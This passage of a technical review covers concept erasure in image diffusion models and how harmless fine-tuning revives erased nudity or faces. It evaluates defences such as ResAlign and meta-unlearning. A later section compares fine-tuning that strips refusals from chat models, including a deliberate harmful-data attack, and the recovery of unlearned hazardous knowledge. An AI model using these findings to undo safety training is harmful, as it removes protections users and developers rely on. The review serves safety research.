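The second and third rows both use LoRA for fine-tuning, but they have the best and the worst outcomes because the group had *erased* nudity differently. The LoRA erasure ran at ten times the learning rate of the full one and left less nudity, and the group suggests that it removed the concept more aggressively. It also changed ordinary pictures slightly more, scoring 0.186 against 0.161 on a measure of how far images for everyday captions differ from the original model's. That fits the repair explanation, since a larger change to ordinary pictures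 gives later training more to correct. Testing the missing combination, LoRA erasure followed by full fine-tuning, would show whether such an erasure is fragile under any kind of training.

Even this pattern doesn't hold across the group's other tests. Averaged over the three cartoon sets and a wider range of prompts, nudity after ESD rose by 16 points when both stages used full training and by 13 when both used LoRA. After SDD, it rose by 21 points with full training and 25 with LoRA. The group also fine-tuned with LoRA at ten times the learning rate it used for full fine-tuning, as standard scripts recommend. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because with LoRA the rate applies to two thin matrices whose product changes the model.

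#### The three SPQR profiles

Alam and colleagues defined three fine-tuning profiles. *Standard* trains every weight in the image network for 10 to 20 epochs, *Moderate* trains only the cross-attention layers for 3 to 8 epochs, and *Lite* trains a LoRA for 1 to 3. The listed learning rate is 0.0001 for all three. These are the robustness scores after training on the general photographs:

| Method | Standard | Moderate | Lite |
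|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 |

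LoRA gave the highest score, or tied for it, with seven of the eleven methods. But the profiles differ in training length as well as in which weights they train. A Lite run is between a third and a twentieth as long as a Standard one, so Lite's advantage could come entirely from stopping sooner. The table doesn't have enough information to check this.

Less training isn't always safer in this table, either. The Moderate profile trains fewer weights for less time than Standard, yet seven of the methods scored lower with it. One of them is UCE, whose score fell from 0.942 to 0.786 when training was confined to the layers UCE edits. AdvUnlearn did worst with Lite. The paper's main text describes Lite as also adding LoRAs to the text encoder, the part that AdvUnlearn edits in its most robust form.

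The group attributes the high LoRA scores to small, confined updates that barely affect the safety features. If that fully explained the scores, they should be close to 0.5, the value for no change. But ESD's 0.950 implies that harmful output fell by almost three percentage points. SalUn's 1.000 implies a fall of more than seven points from a start of 0.2%, the same kind of impossible result as in the Standard scores. The Lite column is therefore poor evidence that LoRA preserves an erasure.

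In a second test, the same group varied only the LoRA's rank, which limits how much the LoRA can learn. The last column repeats the Standard scores for comparison.

| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 | 0.684 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 | 0.942 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 | 0.684 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.159 |

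Robustness fell with every increase in LoRA rank, including on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. This is the clearest evidence that a LoRA's size matters. By the group's formula, going from rank 4 to rank 16 added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points of harmful output, depending on the method.

The last column shows that smaller updates are not always safer. Full fine-tuning has far more capacity than any LoRA and ran for much longer, and as expected, it had the lowest score for ESD. But for UCE, SPM and AdvUnlearn, a rank-16 LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. Long training on everyday photographs may have reduced harmful output by itself, and the short LoRA run may have ended before that benefit appeared.

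A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning would involve training with each method until both models predict the noise equally well on new pictures of the same kind as the training data, then counting how often each model draws the erased concept. Users also need this comparison, because they stop fine-tuning when the model can draw what they wanted rather than after a fixed number of epochs.

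## Whether defences built on these explanations work

If an explanation of resurgence is right, a defence that addresses the cause should keep an erased concept from returning. Two such defences partly worked. Modular LoRA, which detaches the safety update during fine-tuning, preserved most of an erasure. Training image classifiers away from their original weights made forgotten images harder to recover.

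ResAlign, meta-unlearning and projected gradient unlearning instead change how a developer erases the concept, so that it should stay erased no matter who later trains the released model. All three reduced resurgence in their designers' tests, but it is less clear that they did so for the reasons the designers give.

### ResAlign: simulating fine-tuning during erasure

Li, Gu and colleagues, who suspect that erasure makes a model safe only at its exact weights, designed ResAlign in July 2025 to keep the model safe at the weights that fine-tuning would reach. If $\theta$ stands for the weights in training and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the same weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, ResAlign minimises

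$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + b\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the usual noise-prediction loss on sexual images with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. The second keeps predictions for harmless prompts close to the original model's. The bracket is the harm that fine-tuning brings back. Each round of training has four steps:

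1. Compute the gradient of the terms that depend only on the current weights.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 5 to 30 steps, with randomly drawn pictures, learning rate, optimizer and choice of LoRA or full training.
3. Work out how a change in $\theta$ would change the harm in the fine-tuned copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws, average the results, and update $\theta$.

Step 3 is the hard one, because the copy's final weights depend on $\theta$ through every training step. Tracing that dependence exactly takes so much memory that one A100 graphics card could handle only three steps for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The group therefore treats $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ as the weights that minimise the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty, $\|\theta_{\text{FT}}-\theta\|^2/2\rho$, for leaving the starting point. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the gradient they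 need is then

$$\frac{\text{gradient at the fine-tuned weights}}{1+\rho h}$$

Where $h$ is large, fine-tuning will overwrite the developer's changes, so ResAlign makes only small changes there. The fraction $1/(1+\rho h)$ has the same form as the one Fazel and colleagues derived for how much of an edit survives later training. ResAlign approximates the division with five rounds of a standard iterative method. Using the plain gradient instead raised the nudity rate after one fine-tuning test from 7% to 16% and shortened training from 58 minutes to 50.

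#### Results on harmless pictures

In the main tests, each model was fully fine-tuned for 200 steps on either DreamBench++ or 100 pictures from DiffusionDB. DreamBench++ contains pictures of people and artistic styles, and its publisher certifies that none are harmful. DiffusionDB is a collection of pictures made by Stable Diffusion users. The table shows the share of images generated from 931 sexual I2P prompts that NudeNet flagged. For the original model, NudeNet flagged 36.0%.

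| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

LCFDSD-NG did worse than plain ESD here. It is a version of an earlier defence against deliberate retraining that Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*.

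ResAlign has the lowest score in every column, but part of its lead over RECE comes from its lower score before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, about 52% of the nudity that erasure had removed returned with ESD, 19% with ResAlign and 23% with RECE, which does not simulate fine-tuning.

ResAlign did little damage to ordinary pictures, with an FID of 18.2, against 16.9 for the original model and 47.2 for LCFDSD-NG. However, sexual prompts, and sometimes harmless prompts that resemble them, produce distorted or mosaic-like images. Replacing the reversed loss with ESD's avoids most of this but weakens the erasure. That version's rate rose from 6.1% to 8.2% after LoRA training on DreamBench++ and to 11.8% after LoRA training on DiffusionDB. The use of LoRA makes these figures hard to compare with the table. A full ResAlign run took about an hour on one A100, compared with 14 minutes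 for ESD.

#### Settings it had not seen

The simulated runs used some prompts from DiffusionDB, so DreamBench++ is the better test of new data, even though the group tested on different DiffusionDB prompts. The group also tried two training methods absent from the simulations. Nudity was 0.1% after Custom Diffusion training on paintings and 0.5% after SVDiff training on faces. These tests compared ResAlign only with the original model, so they don't show whether an ordinary erasure would also have survived.

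The learning rate made almost no difference to nudity after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, which stayed between 4% and 7%, with no upward trend, at learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.001. The top of that range is ten times the highest rate in the simulations.

Li, Xiong and colleagues provide an outside test of ResAlign, though they were promoting their own method, SHACE. They used ResAlign to erase guns, then fine-tuned the model to generate a particular dog. The share of images showing guns rose from 4% to 8% with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, 12% with LoHa and 14% with BOFT, and stayed at 4% with LoRA. With UCE, an erasure method that has no protection against fine-tuning, the share rose from 8% to between 10% and 14% with DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion and LoRA. Each score is based on about 50 images, which is too few to distinguish ResAlign's increases from UCE's. The researchers also searched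 for prompts that would make the ResAlign model produce guns, and succeeded 36% of the time before DreamBooth training and 56% afterwards.

#### Is flatness the reason?

Li, Gu and colleagues explain ResAlign's success by the shape of the loss. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $\sigma$ in a random direction, the average harm regained is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

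where $d$ is the number of weights and the trace adds up the curvature over all directions. On this account, ordinary erasure leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where any small move restores the concept, and ResAlign finds a flatter one. This is a precise version of the idea that erasure is a delicate adjustment. The group offers it as a qualitative explanation and reports no measurements of curvature.

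The formula depends on fine-tuning moves averaging out to zero. Real fine-tuning follows a gradient. After one small step at learning rate $\alpha$, the harm regained is approximately

$$\alpha\; g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{concept}}$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{concept}}$ are the gradients of the ordinary loss on the new pictures and on the erased concept. For small steps this term outweighs the curvature term. ResAlign's bracket penalises both, so its success supports the overlap explanation at least as much as the flatness one.

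The group's experiments somewhat favour overlap over general flatness as the explanation. With the reversed loss alone, nudity after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Adding simulated fine-tuning with a fixed dataset and fixed settings reduced it only to 18.3%. Varying the data reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well reduced it to 1.9%. If general flatness were enough, the fixed simulation should have helped more. However, the varied data included some sexual prompts, so part of the gain may come from training directly against them. Protection also depended on the fine-tuning method. For a model prepared only against LoRA, nudity was 4.5% after LoRA and 9.6% after full fine-tuning.

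The learning-rate result is also hard to reconcile with the flatness explanation, under which regained harm should grow with the square of the distance the weights move. Raising the learning rate 200-fold did not produce this growth. Adding a reward for moving away from the released weights did not produce it either, and nudity was then about 3% on DreamBench++ and 5% on DiffusionDB.

### Meta-unlearning: making the gradients conflict

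Nine months before ResAlign, *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence against people who deliberately retrain a model on the erased concept. The defence was meant to make related harmless knowledge "self-destruct" during such training. A model retrained on nudity, for instance, would no longer be able to draw skin or women properly.

The method adds a second objective to an ordinary erasure. In each round, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the erased concept, then adjusts the original so that this fine-tuning would leave the copy bad at both the erased concept and related harmless pictures. For one fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, the added objective is approximately

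$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \tau\,\|g_{\text{concept}}\|^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_{\text{concept}}\cdot g_{\text{keep}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$ is the ordinary loss on the erased concept, $g_{\text{keep}}$ is the gradient on the harmless pictures, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the self-destruction. Minimising the middle term shrinks the gradient on the concept, which slows relearning. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients oppose each other, so that learning the concept damages the harmless knowledge.

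That last term also matters for benign fine-tuning because the product is symmetric. If a step towards nudity makes the model worse at drawing women, a small step towards drawing women makes it worse at drawing nudity. If the overlap explanation is right, a defence designed against malicious training should therefore also limit accidental resurgence.

The defence worked in a small test in which Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree. The table shows the percentage of images with nudity before fine-tuning and after 300 steps. The original model produced nudity in 97.2% of images.

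| Erasure method | Alone | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, $\eta=1$ | 6.3 → 14.8 | 0.0 → 4.2 |
| ESD-u, $\eta=3$ | 3.5 → 6.3 | 0.0 → 2.8 |
| SDD | 1.4 → 18.3 | 0.0 → 7.7 |
| UCE | 16.9 → 26.8 | 1.4 → 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 → 7.7 | 4.2 → 5.6 |

The scores are all multiples of 1/142, which suggests that each is based on 142 images. The increase fell from 24 images to 11 for SDD, and from 14 to 4 for UCE. For ESD-u with $\eta=3$, the increase was 4 images in both cases, so the whole advantage there comes from erasing more initially.

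Image quality worsened for UCE, whose FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2, but improved for a version of ESD that trains every weight, whose FID fell from 21.4 to 18.5. Sample pictures of harmless subjects looked normal after benign fine-tuning. The self-destruction was only partial under deliberate retraining. After 300 steps on several kinds of nude pictures, between 13% and 49% of images contained nudity, depending on the erasure method.

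Gao and colleagues also came closest to checking the mechanism. While adding the defence to a UCE model, they tracked the product of the two gradients and found a noisy downward trend. They trained only the first cross-attention layer in that run, and didn't test whether resurgence was weaker when the product was lower.

The original meta-unlearning paper used one small set of harmless pictures and reports a single fine-tuning learning rate. Broader tests came later, from groups with competing methods. Li, Gu and colleagues found nudity in 11.3% of images after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, which was better than ESD but much worse than ResAlign. They suggest that meta-unlearning overfits to its fixed simulation and that its approximation is too crude. Aladawi and colleagues added meta-unlearning to ESD-u and repeated the ten-stage test. The golf ball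 peaked at 22.5% instead of 75% and never passed the revival threshold. Van Gogh's style returned after seven concepts instead of six, although its peak was half as high.

The method is also slow. Aladawi and colleagues report that it takes about two hours and more than 40 GB of memory, while Li, Gu and colleagues measured twelve hours.

### Projected gradient unlearning: writing the erasure elsewhere

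Aladawi and colleagues based their April 2026 defence on the overlap explanation. They take a model that someone has already erased and "harden" it in about six minutes:

1. Choose *retain concepts* that look like the erased one, such as a ping-pong ball, pearl, marble and egg for the golf ball.
2. Run the model on those prompts and record the inputs $r$ to each layer.
3. Find the main directions of those inputs, enough to cover a chosen share of their total variation, usually 50% to 90%. Let $P$ be the projection onto them.
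4. Continue the erasure for 100 steps, replacing each layer's gradient $G$ with $G - GP$.

Step 4 removes every part of the update that would act on the retained directions, so the extra erasure changes the model's response to a pearl as little as possible.

The projection applies only to the developer's 100 steps. It doesn't restrict fine-tuning by someone who downloads the model, so that training could still undo the erasure, although the paper states that it is guaranteed not to.

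The method could still help. For a layer that multiplies its input $r$ by a matrix, the gradient from one example is $\delta r^{T}$, where $\delta$ depends on the error, so each row of the gradient is a multiple of $r$. The hardening lies entirely outside the retained directions, so plain gradient descent leaves it untouched if the user's pictures produce inputs within those directions. The protection would then depend on how closely the retain concepts resemble the user's pictures.

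The results don't clearly support this reading. When the retain concepts were sports balls, the golf ball returned after fine-tuning on two concepts. When they were pearls and eggs, it returned after four. The fine-tuning pictures showed golf equipment and other everyday things, which surely resemble sports balls at least as much as they resemble pearls. Aladawi and colleagues conclude that similarity to the erased concept is what matters.

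| Erased model | Alone | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | returns after 6 concepts, peak 71% | doesn't return, peak 29% |
| ESD-u, golf ball | returns after 1, peak 75% | returns after 4, peak 40% |
| ESD-x, golf ball | returns after 4, peak 55% | returns after 4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | doesn't return, peak 24% | doesn't return, peak 14% |
| Receler, golf ball | doesn't return, peak 20% | doesn't return, peak 25% |

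The best result, for Van Gogh, finished just under the 30% threshold. The group also chose the share of variation in step 3 using the same runs it reports. Van Gogh's style returned after eight concepts when the share was 30% or 90%, and did not return when it was 50% or 70%.

The experiment has no control that continues the erasure for 100 steps without the projection, so ESD-u might hold up better simply because it was trained for longer. The projection probably contributes something, since projecting out a larger share delayed the golf ball's return from two concepts to four. Its contribution is more doubtful for UCE and Receler, because their hardening uses the ordinary loss on the retain concepts. That loss has no term for erasure, and the projection then removes most of its gradient.

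Aladawi and colleagues tested two concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one fine-tuning procedure. They report no image-quality scores, so it is unknown whether the defence degrades other images.

### Why a working defence can leave the cause open

Each of these defences changes more than the quantity it targets. ResAlign, for example, trains with a reversed loss at 20 times ESD's learning rate, which may move the weights far from their original values. If so, ResAlign might work for the reason the first explanation gives. None of the three papers reports how far the weights moved.

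A defence can also block the concept's return without removing its cause. If damage from erasure is the real cause, and repairing it brings back the concept through features the two kinds of picture share, then making their gradients conflict would prevent the return but leave the damage in place. The same experiment would also succeed if overlap were the only cause.

The failures are more informative. If erasure failed under any small disturbance, ResAlign with a fixed simulation should have worked, but it mostly didn't. Hardening made no difference at any setting when ESD-x was used to erase the golf ball. That fits the first explanation if ESD-x leaves the visual knowledge intact, as Aladawi and colleagues believe but didn't test.

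A better experiment would compare two models that retain the same amount of the erased concept and whose weights have moved equally far, with only one trained against simulated fine-tuning. If that model resisted resurgence better, neither deeper erasure nor greater weight movement could be the reason. Measuring the curvature and the gradient product in both models would then show which quantity had changed.

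### Other erasure methods of 2026

SHACE (November 2026), which leaves 30 attention heads unchanged during erasure, is one of the few new methods whose designers tested benign fine-tuning. They chose the heads by watching DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion training on five subjects, including dogs, and their main test used the same three methods on a dog. Tests on subjects and methods left out of that selection are fairer. After training on a person, on a vase, or with BOFT or LoHa, 4% of images (about two) showed the erased gun, compared with 10% to 14% (about five to seven) for ResAlign. Freezing randomly chosen heads worked about as well, so these results don't confirm the group's theory about stable heads.

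Other recent work mostly uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attempts to elicit the erased concept, not resistance to later training. In *HOSE*, also from November 2026, Wei, Li and colleagues reduce harmful images by 80% but claim better resistance only to adversarial prompts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) likewise describes concepts re-emerging in response to similar, paraphrased or adversarial prompts, and *VisualErase* (2026) adds probes that use no text. AdvUnlearn's results under fine-tuning suggest that success on such tests is weak evidence that an erasure will last.

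HOSE would be worth testing because its design suits the overlap explanation. It computes a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices and confines that edit to directions that the captions of retained concepts barely use. By the same argument as for projected gradient unlearning, plain gradient descent on those captions should barely change the edit. UCE has a weaker form of this property. Its formula limits changes along directions that preserved concepts use heavily, which may be part of why erased names stay erased. If a concept erased with HOSE came back after fine-tuning on retained captions while the edit stayed intact, changes elsewhere in the network would have to be the cause.

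## Comparison with safety loss in fine-tuned language models

Researchers saw harmless fine-tuning weaken the safety of language models a year before they saw erased concepts return in image generators. Kim, Choi and colleagues took the term "fine-tuning jailbreaking" from that earlier work. Two effects in language models resemble resurgence. A model trained to refuse harmful requests refuses fewer of them after training on harmless text, and a model that has unlearned some knowledge recovers it after training on loosely related text. Concept erasure, like unlearning, is meant to remove an ability, but redirecting methods such as UCE work more like refusal training because they change how the model responds to particular prompts.

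### Models that refuse less

The first effect goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating before and after fine-tuning. Of the three datasets, only LLaVA-Instruct includes pictures.

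| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | LLaVA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% | – |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% | 0% → 18.8% |

The same group's deliberate attack gives a rough ceiling for safety loss. Training on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers raised the share of harmful responses to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Relative to that ceiling, fine-tuning on Alpaca undid about a fifth of Llama 2's safety training and just under a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Resurgence in image generators can be far more complete, as with the celebrities erased by ESD, or far less complete, as with those erased by UCE.

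The effect persists in newer open models. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Full fine-tuning increased compliance more than LoRA did. On the same three instruction datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

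The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. School maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although the maths problems raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Qi and colleagues had suggested that refusals weaken because of forgetting or because being helpful conflicts with being harmless. The difference between datasets favours the second explanation. The maths runs were as long as the Alpaca runs, so forgetting should have affected both, but only Alpaca's examples train a model to do whatever a user asks.

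But the style of the data doesn't reliably predict how much safety a model loses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training of Llama-3.1-8B on the same maths problems, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Orca, another instruction dataset, and the model gave harmful answers to at most 0.19% of requests, compared with 16% after training on Dolly.

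Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If image generators vary as much, many of the smaller differences between erasure methods mean little.

### Knowledge that comes back

The second effect is closer to resurgence. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues made Zephyr-7b-beta, a small chat model, unlearn texts on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They then fine-tuned it on paragraphs of general knowledge that a GPT model had written from public articles, after checking that no paragraph directly answered a test question. A language model scored the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 for the original model, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 5.2 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore restored about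 83% of the lost score, and the figure was nearly the same for two other unlearning methods.

Some of that recovery may come from more fluent English rather than restored knowledge. The group's sample answer from an unlearned model is a string of broken words, which would score badly whatever knowledge the model retained. Training on any well-written text might make the answers more fluent and so raise the score, just as fine-tuning an image generator can raise a CLIP score by improving the background.

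Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama 2 to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off right after "Anthony", the model began to add "Mark", a name absent from the new training text. This happened more often when the pair had been more common in the original lists. The model added "Mark" in every test when the pair had occurred seven times, in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times, and never when it had occurred once.

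They also varied the new training text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. Similarly, fine-tuning an image generator on other celebrities restores an erased face much better than fine-tuning it on objects. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely the text relates to the unlearned material, while Yoon and colleagues found that shared wording mattered more than shared subject.

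In two other tests, Hu and colleagues recovered unlearned names and book titles in over 70% of attempts after light unlearning, but less often as unlearning continued. This is consistent with the first explanation of resurgence, in which small changes to the weights are the easiest to undo. Hu and colleagues also warn that unlearning with LoRA is especially easy to reverse, though the evidence from image generators is mixed.

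### How well the explanations carry over

#### A shallow change in behaviour

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises a common explanation, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged. Cao and colleagues tested part of this directly. They trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using each original chat model's internal activations, then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

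The probes separated harmful from harmless requests at the last word of the request about as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, but only to 87% in the others. The representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and had moved furthest for the requests a model complied with. Models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests therefore still encoded which requests were harmful.

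This rules out the idea that fine-tuning destroys the distinction between harmful and harmless. It doesn't show that any safety training survived, because models without safety training also make that distinction internally, as Cao and colleagues point out. The probe at the request would probably have done just as well if fine-tuning had removed all of the safety training.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports an experiment that copied the final layer's output from a safety-trained model into a fine-tuned one at the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but the result is weaker causal evidence than it seems. Only the conversion into word scores comes after the final layer, so the swap replaces almost the entire computation and would give a similar figure wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

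The paper's recovery test is more informative. After training on 100 Alpaca examples had removed most refusals, training on ten examples of refusing brought the share of harmful answers back to zero. Such fast recovery suggests that the model had kept much of its mechanism for refusing, although a model without any safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. Training such a model on the same ten examples would settle the question.

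For image generators, most of the evidence of this kind comes from deliberate retraining, which quickly restores an erased concept. A probe like the one Cao and colleagues used would have to be applied to the image network rather than the text encoder. ESD, UCE and MACE don't change the text encoder, so a probe there would distinguish Andrew Garfield's name from other names even if the rest of the network retained no information about his face. The control would have to be a generator never trained on images of Garfield.

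#### Similar gradients

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests whether gradient similarity affects safety loss in language models. It ranks Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients match those of openly harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful answers from 6% to 76%, while fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples raised it to 53%. Gradient similarity therefore seems to affect how much safety is lost, but avoiding the most similar examples doesn't prevent the loss.

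The paper's conclusion that the collapse doesn't require conflicting gradients is slightly too strong. The least similar examples in Alpaca may still be fairly similar, since they all show a model following instructions. A stronger test would measure the same similarity for the maths problems that left most of Cao and colleagues' models intact, to see whether it is near zero or negative.

Nobody appears to have run even the weaker test on an image generator. A first experiment that needs little compute would be to rank a few thousand portraits by gradient similarity to an erased celebrity, then fine-tune separately on the top 250 and the bottom 250.

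#### Drift towards the original weights

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the language-model version of this idea, a theory by Ji and colleagues called "elasticity". Pre-training uses far more text than safety training, so the theory predicts a much stronger pull back towards the model's original behaviour. It also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster, which is similar to Kim, Choi and colleagues' suggestion that a larger safety update gives fine-tuning more to undo.

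The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* only partly agree with the theory. The experimenters gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training before fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. Without the extra training, 75% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful after fine-tuning. This rose to 86% with 256 extra safety examples, as the theory predicts, but fell to 60% with about 10,000.

Elasticity concerns a model's outputs, and a model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old weights. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports an experiment in which models were trained on one dataset, and the training was then reversed until their behaviour scores matched those of the original model. They still gave the first dataset a higher probability than the original did, and the gap generally grew with the length of training on it. By the same reasoning, a generator that can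 draw Garfield again may still be quite different from the one before erasure.

Two other studies looked at the weights themselves, and neither supports the idea that fine-tuning simply reverses the safety update. *AsFT* takes the difference between an aligned model's weights and an unaligned model's, which corresponds to that update. Small moves along this direction preserved safety, while moves at right angles to it quickly made the model unsafe. A long enough move backwards would end at the unaligned model, so the finding can't hold for moves of every size. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning can damage refusals without undoing the safety update. Kim, Kwak and colleagues added random noise to Llama 2's weights and found that refusals disappeared while the model's general usefulness fell only slowly. Random noise has no tendency to move the weights back towards their earlier values.

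In language models, refusal seems to be a delicate adjustment that many kinds of disturbance can disrupt. For image generators, drift is still a conjecture, and the success of Modular LoRA is evidence against erasure being that delicate. Adding noise of increasing strength to an erased generator would be a simple way to test whether image erasure is as fragile as refusal.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also measures curvature, which the flatness explanation of ResAlign relies on. Safety training lowered curvature by about two orders of magnitude in most layers, and fine-tuning raised it elevenfold in part of the last layer. But the measure is computed from squared gradients on refusal examples, and those gradients shrink when a model already refuses confidently. The rise in curvature could therefore result from weaker refusals rather than cause them.

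### Learning rate and other training settings

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca at the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 with batches of 128 examples. When they raised the rate to 0.00005 and used smaller batches of 16 to 64, the model generally became more harmful. Training for more epochs didn't always make it more harmful.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treat lost safety as part of a trade-off with built-in limits. But Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that much of the loss comes from poor training settings. They varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. They trained for longer where learning was slower, so that the safer models weren't simply less trained. The table gives their results for Llama 2 fine-tuned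 on Dolly.

| Training | Harmful answers | Usefulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Best settings found | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Averaged weights | 2.7% | 4.33 |

The better settings cut harmful answers by more than two thirds without making the model less useful. They helped less with disguised requests, for which harmful answers fell from 57.5% to 48.9%. The tuned model also answered 75% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, instead of 80%, so it had become somewhat more reluctant in general.

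The third row comes from a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Kim, Kwak and colleagues say that the average retains safety knowledge from the original weights. But with $\eta=0.25$, the value that produced the 2.7%, the original weights' share of the average is $0.25^t$, which is about one in a million after ten updates. Either their code differs from the printed formula, or the method works for another reason.

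*When Safety Routing Breaks* unintentionally supports the view that poor training settings are to blame for safety loss. Its full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00005, which Qi and colleagues had called aggressive. After just 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%, so the training damaged much more than refusals. With LoRA, the MMLU score stayed at 68% and the rate of harmful answers was 2%, lower than before training. But good settings may only postpone the loss. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the rate of harmful answers reached 45% while MMLU was still at 65%. Qwen2.5-7B also lost most of its refusals under full fine-tuning on 100 examples, although its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

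Researchers have tried only part of this on image generators. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that higher learning rates weaken erasure more, as did Alam and colleagues, but neither group reports varying the batch size or averaging the weights. They also did not compare models that had learned the new pictures equally well, the comparison that makes the language-model result persuasive. To make it, researchers could erase nudity from a model, fine-tune copies on cartoons at several learning rates and batch sizes, stop each run when its cartoons reach the same quality, and count the nude images each copy generates.

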